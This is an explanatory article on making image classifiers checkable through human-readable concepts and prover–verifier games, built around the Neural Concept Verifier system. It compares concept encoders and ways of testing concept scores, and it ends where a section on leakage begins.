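# Verifying image classifiers with human-readable concepts and prover–verifier games

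## What is being checked, and the parts of the system

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "coffee mug" or "school bus". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers fitted to labelled examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network chose a particular label. Two lines of research try to make the reason checkable. In one, a model scores the picture for properties that a person can name, called concepts, and the label depends only on those scores. The other is the prover–verifier game, in which one model selects evidence and a second model must decide from that evidence. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system called NCV.

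### What accuracy and heat maps leave open

The usual evidence for a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly. Accuracy describes a whole collection of images, and a classifier can score well on a collection by using a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the label there but isn't part of the intended rule. To show this, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids that vary in size, shape, colour and material. One class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is grey in every training and validation image of that class but randomly coloured in the test images. On the three-class version, a standard image network reached 99.6% accuracy on the validation images but 70.3% on the test images, so the validation accuracy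 alone would not have revealed the problem.

A common next step is to draw a heat map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The map shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties mattered, as Stammer and colleagues show with coloured handwritten digits. In their training images each digit has its own colour, and a network trained on them gets 100% of them right but only 23% once the colours change. The network labelled a zero in the colour of the nines as "nine". The heat map correctly highlights the strokes of the zero, but it doesn't show whether their colour or their shape led to the label. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the same problem with a photograph of a woodpecker. The map highlights the black eye and the red stripe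 on the head, and a reader still has to guess whether colour or shape decided the label.

Correcting a classifier's heat maps may not correct the classifier, because a network can attend to exactly the right cube and still use its grey colour. Stammer and colleagues penalised the network during training whenever its maps strayed from the relevant objects. The maps improved, but test accuracy on the three-class dataset rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. On a seven-class version, it rose from 84.5% to 89.3%.

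Heat maps can still be useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested them in experiments with 1,150 people and found that how much they helped varied widely between three realistic tasks. But researchers still criticize heat maps for not being linked to nameable properties. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) begin with this criticism in *ConEx* and, like Achtibat and colleagues, respond by attaching concepts to the heat maps of an existing network. NCV changes the classifier itself, so that the final decision can use only selected concepts.

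### From an image to a label

Take a class with the rule "a small cube and a small metal sphere", an example from Turan and colleagues. A scene arrives that contains both, along with a large grey cylinder. A model called the concept encoder turns the image into a concept encoding, a list of scores with one entry per concept. (A classifier that predicts the label straight from such a list is a concept bottleneck model.) Two further models, the provers, then each select a fixed number of concepts from the list. The helpful prover, Merlin, tries to lead the verifier to the correct class, and the adversarial prover, Morgana, tries to lead it to a wrong one. With invented scores and a mask size of two, meaning two concepts per selection, the scene might look like this:

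| Concept | Score | Merlin selects | Morgana selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| small cube | 0.97 | yes | |
| small metal sphere | 0.94 | yes | |
| large cylinder | 0.91 | | yes |
| grey object | 0.88 | | yes |
| large cube | 0.03 | | |
| small rubber sphere | 0.02 | | |

The selected concepts and their values form the certificate. The verifier, Arthur, receives one certificate and either names a class or abstains. Arthur does not receive the image, the rest of the concept list or the name of the sender. Arthur should name the right class from "small cube 0.97, small metal sphere 0.94". Morgana's pair is meant to make the scene look like one with a large grey cube and a large cylinder. The safe answer to that pair is "don't know", because a cylinder and something grey can appear in scenes of any class.

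The encoder *g* maps an image *x* to an encoding **c** = *g*(*x*) with *C* entries. A prover outputs a mask *M*(**c**), a list of *C* zeros and ones with exactly *m* ones. Arthur receives *S* = *M*(**c**) ⊙ **c**, where ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Every unselected concept therefore reaches Arthur as a zero. Arthur outputs one of *K* classes, or ⊥ to abstain.

Turan and colleagues use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed while training the other three models. Once the classifier is in use, only Merlin supplies certificates. The mask size is 12 concepts for CLEVR-Hans and 32, out of a vocabulary of 10,000, for photographs. Thirty-two concepts is still a lot for a person to read for every image.

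### Interactive proofs

The terms Merlin, Arthur, completeness and soundness come from theoretical computer science, where the setting is much stricter. An interactive proof is an exchange between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and an honest verifier with little time. Babai and Moran (1988) cast the two as the magician Merlin and King Arthur, who recognises Merlin's abilities but does not trust him. In a fable from Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, the king wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. Checking every arrangement would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, so Merlin instead points to 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies. Arthur can check this in an afternoon without having to trust Merlin.

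Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave the general definition, which also allows the verifier to toss coins and to err with a tiny probability. The statement to prove is that some input *x*, of length |*x*|, has a certain property. Their definition has two conditions, which must hold for every constant *k* once *x* is long enough:

- Completeness: if *x* has the property, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − |*x*|<sup>−*k*</sup>.
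- Soundness: if *x* lacks the property, the verifier accepts with probability at most |*x*|<sup>−*k*</sup>, whatever prover it faces.

One of their examples shows where the probability comes from. A number *y* is a square modulo *x* if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as *y* on division by *x*. The prover claims that *y* is not a square. The verifier secretly tosses *n* coins. For each coin, it picks a fresh random number *z* that shares no factor with *x*, then sends the remainder of *z*² for heads or of *z*²*y* for tails. If the claim is true, the heads numbers are squares and the tails numbers are not, so a sufficiently powerful prover can tell how every coin landed. If the claim is false, all the numbers are squares and the two kinds look alike, so any prover can only guess. The chance of guessing every coin is 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 20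 coins. Babai notes that much weaker odds are enough, such as a winning chance of at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones, because the players can repeat the game and go by the majority.

### The versions used for classifiers

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, carried the idea over to neural networks. They kept the demanding form of both conditions: some prover should be able to help the verifier catch every true case, and no prover should be able to trick it into a single false "yes". Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, gave up on perfection and proposed to measure how close a trained system comes. Turan and colleagues use the same two measurements on concepts. With *S* for Merlin's certificate, *Ŝ* for Morgana's, and (*x*, *y*) for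 an image and its true label drawn at random from the data distribution,

Completeness = P[*A*(*S*) = *y*]

Soundness = P[*A*(*Ŝ*) = *y* or *A*(*Ŝ*) = ⊥].

Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's certificate. Soundness is the share of images that Arthur either classifies correctly or abstains on when the certificate comes from Morgana.

These statements are weaker than the classical ones of the same name. In the classical definition, the probability is over coin flips, and the bound holds for every sufficiently long input. Here, the probability is over images. A soundness of 99.9% means that Morgana's certificate produces a wrong label on about one image in a thousand, and repeating the game on that image does not help, because the trained networks will return the same answer. The failures may also be concentrated in one class. On ImageNet-1k, a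 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one class could fail completely and the average would drop by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the worst class in their definitions, whereas the main figures of Turan and colleagues are averages over all images.

Measured soundness also covers only the one Morgana that somebody trained, whereas classical soundness covers every possible prover. For small problems, a computer can cover every prover by trying every possible selection of features. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a census dataset with 14 columns, where there are only 3,432 ways to select seven. Selecting 32 concepts out of 10,000 allows more than 10<sup>92</sup> certificates for a single image, which is too many to try. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness estimates describe robustness against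 the trained adversary and not against the worst case, so their 100% on CLEVR-Hans means that this Morgana never succeeded on the test images.

Arthur can abstain by answering "don't know". If he had to name a class even for a worthless certificate, Morgana could win by sending irrelevant concepts. But a verifier that always abstains has perfect soundness and zero completeness, so either figure is close to meaningless without the other.

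### Entropy and mutual information

Mutual information measures how much learning the certificate reduces uncertainty about the label. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Suppose a friend glimpses the fair coin and reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. The uncertainty left after the report is −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the report and the result is about 0.53 bits.

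Certificates work the same way. If half of all scenes belong to the running example's class, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a scene belongs. If nine in ten of the scenes that contain "small cube, small metal sphere" belong to the class, that certificate provides 0.53 bits of information about membership, and if all of them do, it provides the full bit. A certificate that occurs equally often inside and outside the class provides no information. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information provided from completeness and soundness, under further assumptions about the data and Morgana's strength.

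### Four meanings of "verifiable"

People who call such a classifier verifiable may have any of four questions in mind. Each question needs different evidence, and the checks that follow are grouped by question.

A concept score may not match the image. For example, the encoder may give "small metal sphere" a score of 0.94 when the sphere is rubber. Merlin, Morgana and Arthur all start from that score, so even a game played perfectly can rely on a false description of the image. A result from Stammer and colleagues suggests that encoder errors lower accuracy. After they had corrected the reasoning of their concept-based classifier, it reached 91.3% on the clean three-class test images, and close to 100% when they replaced the encoder's output with the true object descriptions. Checking the scores requires images whose contents are already known.

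The prover–verifier game addresses whether the certificate supports the label. Completeness and soundness are measurements that bear on this question, and the bound on mutual information has been proved to hold under its assumptions.

Checking whether the label follows the intended rule requires knowing that rule and having images in which the rule and the shortcut give different labels. In the running example, Turan and colleagues state the rule as a small cube and a small metal sphere, but Stammer and colleagues, who made the dataset, defined the class by a small *metal cube* and a small sphere. The sphere is metal in all their training and validation images but may be rubber in the test images, so by their definition "metal sphere" is the shortcut. On the training images, the certificate "small cube, small metal sphere" is equally informative under either rule. Wäldchen and colleagues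 acknowledge that their adversary does not remove misleading correlations already in the data. In their census data, for example, marital status can stand in for sex.

Wäldchen and colleagues imagine an auditor who brings a separate Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier. Even if the classifier passes, the company could use a different one on real applicants, and the auditor's figures would be the same. Showing that the tested classifier made each real decision requires evidence about the computation behind that decision, which tests on sample images cannot provide.

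## Choosing how to turn an image into concepts

NCV freezes the concept encoder before the game starts, so a property that the encoder doesn't score can never appear in a certificate. Turan and colleagues require that people can understand the encoder's concepts, that the concepts carry enough information for the task, and that the encoder works independently of the provers and the verifier. The encoder can use many concepts to describe an image, because the provers shorten the description. Encoders differ mainly in where their concepts come from: human annotations, a list of phrases, clusters of object properties, or patterns inside an existing network.

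### Concepts from annotations

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of classifier its name and usual training recipes. Their training images are annotated with concepts as well as labels. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-ray examples using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to distinguish 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. To build the bottleneck, they took an ordinary network, resized one layer to one unit per concept, and added a training loss that pulls each unit towards its annotation.

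Call the part from image to concepts *g* and the part from concepts to label *f*. For an image *x* with annotated concepts *c* and label *y*, let *L*<sub>C</sub> be the error on the concepts and *L*<sub>Y</sub> the error on the label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits *g* by minimising *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*) and fits *f* to the annotations by minimising *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*c*), *y*). While it learns, *f* never receives a predicted concept.
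- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way and then fits *f* to its predictions, minimising *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
- Joint training fits both parts together by minimising *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*), where λ sets the weight of the concept error.

With λ at zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. NCV follows the sequential pattern, since Arthur learns from the scores of a fixed encoder.

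| Training | Error in x-ray grade (root mean square) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The 9.3% comes from fitting linear predictors of the attributes to the ordinary network's internal values after training. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on x-rays. Joint training recovered most of the loss, with λ at only 0.01. But it also lets the label error change the concept scores, which may then contain label information that the annotators never put there (leakage). With independent training, *f* cannot learn to use this extra information. Someone building a classifier for audit might accept independent training's four additional errors per hundred birds for that reason.

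A person can also correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she overwrites that score and *f* recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. The correction only changes a value inside the model, so correcting a swelling score can improve the grade even though swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. In NCV, a correction might also change which other concepts Merlin selects, because Merlin reads the whole encoding.

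The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the annotation "black wings". An encoder trained on these annotations learns what is usual for the species, and it may predict black wings for a crow whose wings are out of view. The x-ray annotations describe individual images, so they don't have this problem.

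Supervised concepts suit a field that already has an agreed list of concepts and people qualified to apply it, as radiology does for arthritis. The encoder can be small. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) trained a single linear layer to predict annotated attributes from the output of a pretrained image network, and compared it with encoders that use no annotations. Across the bottlenecks tested, higher accuracy often came with lower precision, the share of active concepts that the annotations confirm. A builder who can afford some annotation therefore has a reason to use it even when an annotation-free encoder already classifies well.

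### Concepts from a list of phrases

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learned from captioned pictures to output similar vectors for an image and a fitting caption. This makes any phrase usable as a concept. If *E*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) is the vector of the image and *E*<sub>T</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) the vector of phrase *j*, the concept score is the cosine of the angle between them:

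*c*<sub>j</sub> = ⟨*E*<sub>I</sub>(*x*), *E*<sub>T</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>)⟩ / (‖*E*<sub>I</sub>(*x*)‖ ‖*E*<sub>T</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>)‖)

For photographs, Turan and colleagues use the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION, a large collection of images and captions from the web. They compute the cosine between each image's vector and all 10,000 phrase vectors. This takes one pass through the image network and 10,000 multiplications of short vectors per image. The phrase vectors need computing only once.

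The vocabulary is worth checking carefully before training, because near-duplicates both score high and can use up places in a certificate. The five concepts that NCV selects most often for ImageNet's "candle" class include "candle", "candles" and "yen". Turan and colleagues deliberately left class names in the list. They point out that the models receive only similarity scores and no labels, but a certificate that supports "candle" with "candle" gives a reader little to check. Removing the class names also has a drawback, because many ImageNet classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that no combination of common words describes well.

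The scores are also hard to interpret individually. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) rescales each concept's scores so that the lowest training score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This puts the concepts on a common range but doesn't separate related ones. In the paper's pictures of cats, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, and "tail" scores high even on photographs that show only a face.

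Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, deal with the overlap by looking for a few phrases that together rebuild the image vector. Their vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, also from LAION captions, and they drop phrases whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9 with one another. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, so they first subtract the average image vector from the image and the average phrase vector from each phrase, then rescale everything to length one. With *z* for the resulting image vector and the phrase vectors as the columns of a matrix *C*, SpLiCE finds the weights *w* that minimise

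‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2λ Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>, with every *w*<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0.

The first term rewards a close reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This λ is unrelated to the one in joint training. In practice, 5 to 20 phrases keep a positive weight.

Take a photograph of a fedora at a rodeo and a vocabulary of five phrases. In this invented example, the vectors for "fedora" and "rodeo" are at right angles and *z* is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. "Hats" has a cosine of 0.8 with "fedora", "cowgirl" has a cosine of 0.8 with "rodeo", and all other pairs of phrases are at right angles. With λ = 0.2, the two encodings are:

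| Phrase | Dense similarity | Sparse weight |
|---|---|---|
| fedora | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| hats | 0.64 | 0 |
| rodeo | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| cowgirl | 0.48 | 0 |
| candle | 0 | 0 |

Because "fedora" and "rodeo" are at right angles, each has a weight equal to its cosine with the image vector minus λ. Subtracting the two weighted concepts from the image vector leaves 0.2 times "fedora" plus 0.2 times "rodeo". The dot product of "hats" with this remainder is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This is less than λ, which is 0.2, so adding "hats" would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The same holds for "cowgirl".

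A sparse weight of zero for "hats" means that other phrases have already accounted for any hat in the picture, not that the picture lacks one. Arthur also receives zeros for unselected concepts, so if Merlin selects a concept whose sparse weight is zero, the certificate doesn't change. Merlin therefore cannot use a SpLiCE code to show that something is absent. With a dense encoding, by contrast, Arthur receives a low cosine as a number.

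Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. It is unclear, for example, what a negative amount of "tiger" would be. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly but brought in phrases for things that were not in the picture. The method also assumes that adding CLIP vectors roughly corresponds to combining their contents. To test this, they put two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas. The best mixture of the two separate vectors had weights of 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, but its cosine with the vector of the combined picture was only 0.76, so the assumption is a fairly loose approximation.

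A SpLiCE code loses some of the information in the image vector. With 20 to 35 phrases, classification accuracy without further training fell from 67% to 66% on a dataset of scenes, and from 92% to 83% on the object dataset VOC 2007. But a person can read and edit the code. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The codes can also reveal oddities in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

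SpLiCE has to solve a new optimisation problem for every image. Bhalla and colleagues run it in batches on a graphics processor, where 1,024 images take fewer than 1,000 iterations. Turan and colleagues avoid this step by giving the provers the dense cosines. That is sensible if people will read only the certificates, but the sparse code is easier to work with if they will inspect whole encodings.

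### Concepts attached to objects

A list of phrases for the whole image doesn't record which properties belong to the same object. The list "small, large, metal, rubber, cube, sphere" fits both a small metal cube beside a large rubber sphere and a large rubber cube beside a small metal sphere. The rules in CLEVR-Hans depend on how properties are combined in each object, so for those scenes Turan and colleagues use a different encoder, from *Neural Concept Binder* (2024). It describes each object separately and learns from unlabelled images.

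The first stage is a network that Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, call SysBinder. Its output is a set of slots, one vector per object, and each slot consists of blocks, which are shorter vectors for single properties such as colour or shape. It works as follows:

1. An image network turns the picture into feature vectors for its different locations, and every slot starts from a random vector.
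2. At each location, the model divides one unit of attention among the slots according to how well they match the features there. Each slot then takes an average of the features, weighted by its share.
3. The model cuts this average into equal segments, one per block, and a separate small network updates each block from its segment.
4. The model replaces each block *s* with a mixture of prototype vectors learned for that block: *s* ← softmax(*sP*ᵀ/√*d*) *P*. The rows of *P* are the prototypes, *d* is the length of the block, and softmax turns the match with each prototype into positive weights that add up to one.
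5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat several times.

A decoder then rebuilds the image from the blocks, and the reconstruction error trains the whole system. Dividing the attention encourages each slot to cover one object, while the separate updates and the prototypes encourage each block to hold one property. The training does not ensure that these properties are ones a person would name.

In the second stage, Neural Concept Binder turns the blocks into discrete codes. For each block position, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups the vectors from many images and numbers the groups. The system stores representative vectors from each group with the group's number. For a new image, it compares each block with the stored vectors for that position and outputs the group number of the nearest one. An object becomes a short row of codes such as B4 or K1, where the letter gives the block and the number gives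 the group.

The codes contain at most 16 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the SysBinder vectors they replace, but they lose little information about an object's properties. *Neural Concept Binder* tested this by training a simple classifier to predict those properties from each encoding. With 2,000 training examples from CLEVR scenes, the classifier was 97.3% accurate using the codes and 98.9% accurate using the continuous vectors. With only 20 examples, it was more accurate using the codes, at 88.6% compared with 79.1%. This makes the codes attractive to someone who can label a few dozen objects but not thousands.

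The codes have no names, so the certificate "small cube, small metal sphere" from the running example is a person's translation of selected codes. Its quality depends on how well the person inspects those codes. A person can look at examples of one code or compare examples of two codes side by side. The decoder can also redraw an object with one block swapped, which shows what that block changes. Distances between the stored vectors show which codes the system treats as similar, so a person can notice when that similarity makes no visual sense.

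Inspection often reveals untidy concepts. In one case, a classifier for the rule "large grey cube" relied on five codes. A person who looked at the examples read three of them as "grey", one as "large" and one as "red or grey", and summed up the learned rule as "a large gray object", which leaves out the cube. Duplicates are easy to repair, because a person can merge two codes by giving them the same number. A person can also delete a stored vector to remove a bad example, or add one to extend a concept or create a new one. In tests on picture puzzles, such edits by simulated human users clearly improved the results. Edits by GPT-4 helped when the puzzles came with few examples but made the results worse when there were more, because its inconsistent descriptions led it to merge and remove too much.

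For CLEVR-Hans, Turan and colleagues pretrained this encoder on the closely related CLEVR scenes. It gives the provers 64 features per image to choose from. Ordinary photographs are harder, because the codes are only as good as the slots and blocks they are built from.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) offers a simpler method for photographs that requires no new annotations. A pretrained detector proposes boxes around objects, and the system discards those that are too small, too large, too uncertain or too similar to a better one. An existing concept encoder then scores the whole image and each remaining crop, which takes up to *k* + 1 encodings for *k* objects.

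The system then has to combine the encodings. Placing them end to end keeps the objects separate, but with 10,000 phrases and ten objects the result has 110,000 entries. Taking the sum or maximum of each concept's scores keeps the list at its original length but discards which crop supplied which score, so the cube-and-sphere ambiguity returns. Counting the crops in which a concept has a non-zero score helps with rules about numbers, but only makes sense if the scores are sparse or discrete. Dense cosines are almost never exactly zero, so the count would almost always equal the number of crops.

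The same work introduces COCOLogic, a test set of photographs in ten classes defined by logical rules about objects, such as "Pair of Pets" and "Animal Meets Traffic". Turan and colleagues also use COCOLogic, but with CLIP scores for the whole image.

### Concepts found inside a network

A list of phrases contains only the concepts its compiler thought to include. A sparse autoencoder instead finds concepts in the vectors that a network already computes. It learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each vector as a combination of a few of them, with non-negative weights that serve as concept scores. SpLiCE does similar arithmetic with the vectors of known phrases, but a sparse autoencoder's directions are learned and have to be named afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied this method to CLIP, named the directions automatically, and trained linear classifiers on the concept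 scores for several datasets without extracting the concepts again for each one.

Sparse autoencoders can learn many dictionaries that rebuild the same vectors equally well, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. Small changes to the sparsity, the dictionary size or the random starting point can produce very different concepts, so an auditor who has checked the names for one dictionary has to start again after retraining.

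Rocchi and colleagues suggest a partial test, which checks whether the direction *v* of an annotated concept can be approximated by a few dictionary directions *D*<sub>i</sub> with weights α<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, so that *v* ≈ Σ α<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>i</sub>. If this works for many annotated concepts, the dictionary has captured at least some structure that people recognise. The test doesn't assess the remaining directions, which are the majority in a large dictionary.

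Large dictionaries are also impractical, because nobody is going to check thousands of concept names. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the dictionary before naming anything. It first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the output of a frozen image network. It then selects concepts in rounds. Each round finds the images on which the concepts selected so far reproduce the teacher's output worst, and locates the parts of those images that the teacher relies on but the concepts miss. From the directions active in those parts, the method adds the one that best explains the remaining error. Finally, it trains the concept-based classifier to work with the first concept alone, the first two, and so on, so that the classifier can stop early on easy images and use more concepts on hard ones.

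This leaves a few dozen concepts to name. An automatic naming system can test each proposed name by generating or editing images, for example to find out whether a concept depends on colour or shape, and a person can realistically check the results. On six image datasets and two text datasets, AnyBottle stayed close to the teacher's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as other annotation-free methods. One dataset contains close-up photographs of skin lesions, which CLIP and lists of web phrases are unlikely to cover in enough detail. AnyBottle allows a different encoder for such a field, because it works with any frozen image network and needs no matching text network. However, it uses concepts in the same fixed order for every image, whereas Merlin selects them anew for each image.

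### What the layer after the concepts can express

Most concept bottleneck models end in a linear layer, which multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight for each class and adds up the results. A person can read off what each concept contributes, but that contribution can't depend on any other concept.

Turan and colleagues show the effect with a toy dataset. Each image contains one to four shapes, each a square or circle in orange or blue. The classifier receives perfect concepts, which give, for each position, whether there is a shape and, if so, its form and colour. The images are labelled by one of two rules. The first, which they call XOR (exclusive or), puts an image in class one if it contains either an orange square or a blue circle. The second puts an image in class one if it contains exactly one blue shape. They compared a linear layer with a neural network that has one hidden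 layer of 16 units, training on 80% of 5,000 generated examples and testing on the rest.

| Final layer | Accuracy on XOR | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.766 | 0.677 |
| Small neural network | 0.953 | 0.982 |

A short calculation shows why more training would not rescue the linear layer. Consider images with a single shape, and let *s* be the linear score, positive for class one and negative for class two. Colour and form contribute separately to *s*, so

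*s*(orange square) + *s*(blue circle) = *s*(blue square) + *s*(orange circle).

The rule requires both scores on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. The counting rule fails in the same way on images with two squares. The scores for "both blue" and "both orange" would have to be negative and the scores for the two mixed images positive, but the two sums are again equal.

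The linear layer's score of 0.766 is weak, because a program that always answers "class one" could do as well. If images are equally likely to contain one, two, three or four shapes, the four kinds of shape are equally common, and an image with both an orange square and a blue circle counts as class one, then 76.6% of the images would belong to class one.

Turan and colleagues note that any rule becomes linear with the right concepts. With a concept "exactly one blue object", the counting task needs a single weight. For XOR, two concepts would be enough: one for images that have an orange square but lack a blue circle, and one for the reverse. But these concepts are harder for an encoder to detect and more cumbersome to read. Each task also needs its own concepts, since "exactly one blue object" is useless for the XOR rule. If the concepts become specific enough to the task, the encoder makes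 the decision itself, and the certificate doesn't explain what happens inside the encoder.

One intermediate design, used by Kazmierczak and colleagues, is the Choquet integral, which takes the weighted sum of concept scores and adds two weighted terms for each pair of concepts: the smaller of their scores and the larger. The smaller score is high only if both concepts are present, so it acts as a soft "and", while the larger acts as a soft "or". All weights are non-negative and add up to one. A concept's total contribution is its own weight plus half the weights of the pairs it belongs to, so a person can still work it out from the weights. Accuracy can be low when many concepts are reduced to a few such combinations. With eight combinations for 200 bird species, it was only 34%, about the same as the best competing method at that size.

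NCV has no readable final layer because Arthur is a nonlinear network. The small certificate and the game are meant to make up for the lost transparency. Turan and colleagues found that purely linear players did consistently worse. They recommend a small ordinary network for CLIP scores, which come in a fixed order. For the slots of Neural Concept Binder, which have no natural order, they use a Set Transformer, a network that treats its inputs as an unordered set.

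### Comparing the encoders

The choice between discrete and continuous scores also affects what an auditor can later measure about the game. Measuring average precision requires finding other images with exactly the same certificate. Discrete codes recur across images, but a set of 32 cosines with many decimal places almost never repeats.

| Encoder | Annotation needed | Scores | Level | Cost per image | Suitable when |
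|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised bottleneck | Concepts for the training images | Continuous, trained on yes/no or graded annotations | Usually image | One network pass | Experts share a list of concepts and can annotate |
| CLIP similarity | None, only a list of phrases | Continuous, dense | Image | One network pass and one cosine per phrase | The pictures are everyday photographs and speed matters |
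| SpLiCE | None, only a list of phrases | Continuous, mostly zero | Image | One network pass and one regression | People will read or edit whole encodings |
| Neural Concept Binder | None for training, but people must interpret the codes | Discrete | Object and property | Several rounds of attention and a search for the nearest stored vectors | Scenes are simple and rules combine properties of single objects |
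| Object crops | None beyond the pretrained models | Depends on the encoder used for the crops | Object, unless the scores are pooled | One detector pass and up to *k* + 1 encodings | Rules concern objects in photographs |
| Sparse autoencoder, named afterwards | None for training, but people should check the names | Continuous, mostly zero | Image, or image regions pooled into one score | One network pass and one autoencoder pass | No phrase list covers the field, and somebody can check the names |

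## Testing whether the concepts mean what their names say

The game uses the encoder's scores without checking them, so it makes sense to test them before training the players. There are three tests, and an encoder can pass one and fail another. The first compares the scores with what people see in each image. The second checks whether the scores carry information about the label that the concept names don't account for. The third checks whether each score depends on the right part of the image.

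### Accuracy against labels for each image

The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used come from the CUB dataset. For the original labels, one annotator per image marked 312 attributes as present or absent and recorded how certain they were. Evaluations of concept bottleneck models usually use Koh and colleagues' species votes instead. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how these votes affect the results.

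The votes give each species its own list of concepts, so a network that recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up the list, without using the wing or the beak. An encoder that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score only about 82%, because that is the share of image–concept pairs on which the annotations match the votes. Keeping only the annotations marked as definite discards almost half of the pairs and raises the match to just 84%, so doubtful annotations explain little of the mismatch.

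Some mismatches arise because the bird's pose hides a part, and others because the vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Annotators also make mistakes, such as marking body and tail concepts on a photograph that shows only a head. In nearly two thirds of the mismatches, the annotator saw a concept that the species list marks as absent.

Saralajew and colleagues tested a standard concept bottleneck model trained on the votes. Its accuracy was 94.6% against the votes and 81.1% against the annotations of each image. Copying the votes would score about 82% against the image annotations, so the 81.1% is no evidence that the model detects concepts in individual images rather than recognising the species.

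Accuracy also overstates an encoder's performance when concepts are rare, because always answering "absent" is then mostly right. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Among models trained on the annotations of each image, the standard model had a higher accuracy than an encoder restricted to small image patches (80.2% against 74.8%) but a lower AUC (0.64 against 0.70).

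Species votes also distort tests of human corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) presents a model that updates its other concepts whenever a user corrects one. On CUB, correcting five concepts raised its accuracy from about 72% to 96.9%. But the corrected values come from the species votes, so each correction is partly a hint about the species, and some may describe features that aren't visible in the photograph.

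Testing an encoder that came without annotations, such as CLIP with a list of phrases, requires labelling a sample of images. Annotators should describe what they see in each image, with "not visible" as a separate answer.

### Defining and measuring leakage

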